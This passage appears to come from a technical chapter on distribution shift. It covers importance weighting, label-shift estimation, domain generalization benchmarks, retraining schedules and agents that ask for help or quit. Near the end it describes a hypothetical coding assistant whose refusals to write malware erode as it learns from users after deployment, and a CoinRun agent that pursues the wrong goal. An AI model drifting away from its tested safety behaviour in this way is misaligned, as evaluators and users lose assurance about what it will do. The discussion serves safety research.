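For example, a model might make 19 mistakes on 950 common cases and 20 mistakes on 50 rare ones in an old test set. Its unweighted error is 39/1,000, or 3.9%. With a weight of 0.53 on each common case and 10 on each rare one, the error is (19 × 0.53 + 20 × 10)/1,000, or 21%, which is the error the model will have in deployment. A developer can use the same weights in training, so that a mistake on a rare case counts 19 times as much as a mistake on a common one.

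The correction makes the estimate less precise, because half of the total weight now rests on 50 examples. If the losses are independent and have the same variance σ², a weighted average of them has variance

σ² × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)²

An ordinary average of n losses has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of unweighted examples that would be just as informative:

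effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 950 × 0.53² + 50 × 10², or about 5,260. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000²/5,260, or about 190. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 95% margin on the error widens from 4.3 points to 9.9.

In this example the developer knew the groups and their shares. Usually nobody does, but a classifier that tells old inputs from new ones can supply the weights without any new labels. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes how to mix equal numbers of old and new inputs, train the classifier on them, and use its odds that an input is new as the weight. In the mixture, a rare case is new with probability 0.50/(0.50 + 0.05), or 10/11, so the odds are 10 to 1 and the weight is again 10.

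The chapter also suggests capping the weights, which reduces random error in the estimate but adds systematic error. With a cap of 5, the effective sample size in this example rises from 190 to about 370, but the estimated error drops to 14.7%, well below the true 21%.

The method works less well when the old data contain fewer of the cases that matter. If only one of the 1,000 examples had been a rare case, it would have a weight of 500, and the effective sample size would be 4. If the old data had no such cases, just as the start-up's blood samples had none from healthy older men, there would be no examples of them to weight.

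### Working backwards to the prevalence

Lipton and colleagues illustrate label shift with a hospital that trains a pneumonia detector on X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the detector flags 5% of patients. The hospital wants to know the real rate, which may be even higher, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare tends to underestimate its probability in doubtful cases.

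The medical test gives the simplest version of their answer. If π is the unknown prevalence, positive results come from the ill people the test catches and the healthy people it wrongly flags:

share flagged = 0.9 × π + 0.2 × (1 − π)

If the test flags 23.5% of people, then 0.235 = 0.2 + 0.7π, so π = 0.035/0.7 = 5%. Researchers use the same equation to correct the output of AI-text detectors on web pages. Epidemiologists were using it by 1966, and George Forman, who collected the spam messages, revisited it in 2008.

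With more than two categories, there is one such equation for each answer the model can give, and a matrix holds them all. For the medical test, with "ill" first and "healthy" second:

| | Share of results | = | If ill | If healthy | × | Unknown share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.235 | | 0.9 | 0.2 | | 0.05 (ill) |
| Negative | 0.765 | | 0.1 | 0.8 | | 0.95 (healthy) |

In general, μ = Cπ. Here μ lists how often the model gives each answer in deployment, and π lists the unknown shares of the true categories. The entry of C in row i and column j is the probability that the model answers i when the truth is j, which the developer measures on old labelled data. The solution is

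π = C⁻¹μ

Dividing each group's share of the new population by its share of the old one gives importance weights for retraining. If 50% of the old population was ill and 5% of the new one is, each ill person gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each healthy person gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

The model can be inaccurate, but C must have an inverse. A test that flags half of the ill and half of the healthy flags half of everyone at any prevalence, so its results carry no information about prevalence. A weak test magnifies sampling error. In the example, the developer divides by 0.7, the difference between the rates of positive results among the ill and the healthy. With 1,000 new patients, the flagged share has a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, which becomes 3.8 points in the prevalence estimate. If the test flagged 55% of the ill and 50% of the healthy, the developer would divide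 by 0.05, and each point of sampling error in the flagged share would add 20 points of error to the estimate.

The estimate also depends on p(x given y) staying fixed, and a change in it can't be detected from the test results alone. Suppose the prevalence is 5%, but a winter cold raises the share of healthy people who test positive from 20% to 30%. The test now flags 33% of people, and the equation gives a prevalence of 19%. Like any label-shift correction, this one also requires every category to have been in the old data.

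### Training for shifts in advance

A developer who has data from several hospitals, countries or cameras can try to train a model that will also work on data from a new one. Plain training pools all the data and minimises the average error. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, which differ in what they optimise.

Distributionally robust training minimises the error on the worst group instead of the average error. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two rules. The first is wrong 30% of the time everywhere, while the second is never wrong in half of the places and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Plain training picks the second rule because its average error is lower, at 25%. Robust training picks the first because its worst error is 30% instead of 50%.

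Invariant training looks for features that predict the answer in the same way everywhere. Suppose doctors at one hospital draw ink around 90% of the skin lesions that turn out to be cancerous, while doctors at another hardly use ink. The best way to predict cancer from the ink differs between the hospitals, so the method should discard the ink and keep features such as shape, for which the same final classifier works best at both hospitals.

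*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that these methods were barely better than plain training, if at all. The experiments covered eight methods and seven collections of images, and involved training 45,900 networks. They held out one domain at a time, such as sketches or a new camera location. Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the new domains, compared with 66.0% for invariant training, 65.5% for robust training and 67.2% for the best method. Earlier papers had reported larger gains, but often over a baseline with a smaller network and less careful tuning.

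The averages are a slightly unfair test of robust training, which gives up average accuracy by design. Invariant training also had one clear success, on a collection where the link between a digit's colour and its label changes between domains. When the researchers chose each method's settings using labelled data from the new domain, invariant training scored 70.2% there and plain training 58.5%. When they chose settings using only the training domains, both scored about 52%. So invariant training could ignore colour only when its settings were chosen using the labels it was supposed to make unnecessary. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

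Plain training has remained hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a study from the same year in which better-tuned plain training outperformed all the recent methods on Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests. The starting point has changed more. According to *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of programs that label every part of an image, older methods tried to extract general features from the training data, while newer ones try to preserve the features of a model pretrained on huge collections from the web. This raises the same question as CLIP and sketches did, whether the new domain was ever new to the model. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) proposes to score methods separately on images that the pretrained model already matches well to their labels and on images that it doesn't.

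In the most recent large comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine video, sound, text or vibration. They call the special methods' gains over plain training marginal, but their results are slightly more favorable than that summary suggests. For four tasks, the table compares plain training with the best of eight special methods and with a model trained on the new domain itself.

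| Task | Plain training (%) | Best special method (%) | Trained on the new domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen activities, from video and sound | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons, from video and sound | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Positive or negative opinion, from video, sound and text | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Faults in motors, from vibration and sound | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |

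Gains of 5 and 8 points would matter to a factory. But the best method differs between tasks, and the one that did best on the kitchen videos did slightly worse on the motors than plain training. Picking the best of eight after seeing the results also makes the winner look better than it is, as it did with the archers. In every row, having data from the new domain helped more than any method designed to work without it.

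### How fast must the updates be?

New data can be used to retrain the model. For a slow shift, *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends starting from the existing parameters and taking a few training steps on recent cases. If the task changes completely, for instance from distinguishing cats and dogs to distinguishing white and black animals, it says there is little alternative to collecting new labels and training from scratch.

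It can be argued that the existence of a shift matters less than its speed relative to the speed of updating. Suppose a model's error rises by r percentage points for each month its training data age. The developer retrains every T months, and correct answers take L months to arrive. Just after retraining, the newest labelled data are already L months old, and they age by another T months before the next round. On average,

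extra error = r × (L + T/2)

With r = 1 and immediate labels, retraining once a year adds 6 points of error on average, and retraining once a month adds half a point. But a bank may need a year to learn whether a borrower has defaulted. With that delay (L = 12), monthly retraining still leaves 12.5 points of extra error, and daily retraining would remove only half a point of that. The bank would gain more from an earlier sign of trouble, such as a missed first payment, than from retraining more often.

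The formula assumes steady drift. In a sudden shift, the damage depends on how many decisions the model makes before somebody notices and replaces it. When the model's own decisions cause the shift, fast retraining sometimes fails to converge on a stable model.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz saw promise in test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to unlabelled inputs as they arrive instead of waiting for labels. A simple example is an alarm that reports a machine as faulty when it runs 10 degrees hotter than average, and recalculates that average from recent readings. If the thermometer starts reading 5 degrees too high, recalculating corrects the error. But if readings rise by 5 degrees because many machines are developing the same fault, recalculating makes the alarm miss some of them. The average rises by the same amount in both cases, so an adjustment based only on the average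 can't be right in both.

### A model that outgrows its test

The fastest possible update is continual learning, in which a model changes its parameters while people are using it. Companies now usually train a language model, freeze it, test it and release it, so users get the same model the testers had. A model that goes on learning after release will differ from the one tested, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) objects that this makes any earlier evaluation out of date.

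The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. Users then push back when it refuses, and most of these users have legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it may gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. Neural networks also tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new (catastrophic forgetting), and the parameters that produce refusals have no special protection. Continuous testing might not help, because the assistant would learn from the tests too.

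These scenarios are hypothetical, and according to the essay, the leading models were still some way from continual learning at scale in January 2026. Its proposals include limiting how far a model may move from the version that evaluators tested, re-evaluating it whenever it passes that limit, and logging what it has learned. Another proposal is to keep the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn, though nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

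Freezing the model doesn't keep an evaluation valid either, because the way people use the model also changes. One compromise is to release updates as separate versions and test each one before release, but testing adds to the delay L. If testing takes a month, the model in the last example has one more point of error, which may be acceptable where an untested mistake could be serious.

### Asking for help, or stopping

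Some shifts will occur before anyone can detect them or retrain the model. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, should then recognise that it is unsure and either ask for help or stop. One example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop. If there is a vase on the worktop in deployment, the training data don't show whether breaking it would be bad.

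Plaut and colleagues tested having an agent ask for help in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent reached it about 95% of the time. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent jumped over it and carried on to the right wall. It still avoided enemies and gaps as well as before, but it was pursuing the wrong goal.

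The researchers then let the agent hand over to an expert player for the rest of a level, and compared rules for deciding when. The two best rules were simple. Under one, the agent asked for help whenever its most probable action had a low probability. Under the other, it asked at random, with the same chance at every step. More elaborate detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level. Plaut suspects that moving a small coin is too subtle a change for methods designed for more obvious ones.

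The second rule probably worked because when a level drags on, the agent has usually missed the coin. The rule depends on pursuit of the wrong goal being harmless. If touching the wall had killed the player, help would often have come too late.

Low confidence is an imperfect signal elsewhere too. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* shows that a network trained on handwritten digits labels some pictures of clothing with very high confidence. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. When a chat model gave its answers a probability of 90%, it was not right 90% of the time. But answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be correct, and this link was stronger in more capable models. A developer can therefore use labelled examples to choose a probability cutoff, then have a person check the answers that fall below it.

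Letting a model quit is easier than finding an expert to help it. In another experiment, 12 language models carried out 144 tasks with software tools, and a separate language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Adding a sentence that told the agent it could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Instructions that listed when it must quit, for example if it couldn't rule out harmful consequences, raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Plaut notes that the experiment had no comparison with a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the gains. The tasks were also more risky than unfamiliar, so this is weaker evidence about distribution shift than the video game experiment.

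Plaut and colleagues study whether caution can be enough when some mistakes are permanent. In the hardest case, an agent has two actions, one that leads to high rewards forever and one that leads to none. It can't find out which is which by trying, but a mentor can tell it. They prove that an agent with a mentor can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. In the long run, both the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero. For example, if the number of questions grew like the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million.

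A second theorem covers agents that have no mentor but can fall back on a safe action that earns no reward. They first explore situations close to familiar ones, then gradually move to less familiar ones. Both results assume that similar situations call for similar behaviour and that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is. The CoinRun detectors couldn't measure unfamiliarity exactly. The coffee-making robot may violate the similarity assumption, since one vase greatly changes what it should do while barely changing the picture.

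Help also takes time to arrive, so designers have to decide what the system does in the meantime. Hodge and colleagues say that any monitor on a safety-critical system should come with a plan that covers the immediate action after an alert, a way to judge how serious the alert is, and the steps to fix the cause. A program that files documents can wait for help, but a car in the fast lane needs a manoeuvre that is safe even when its camera isn't working properly.
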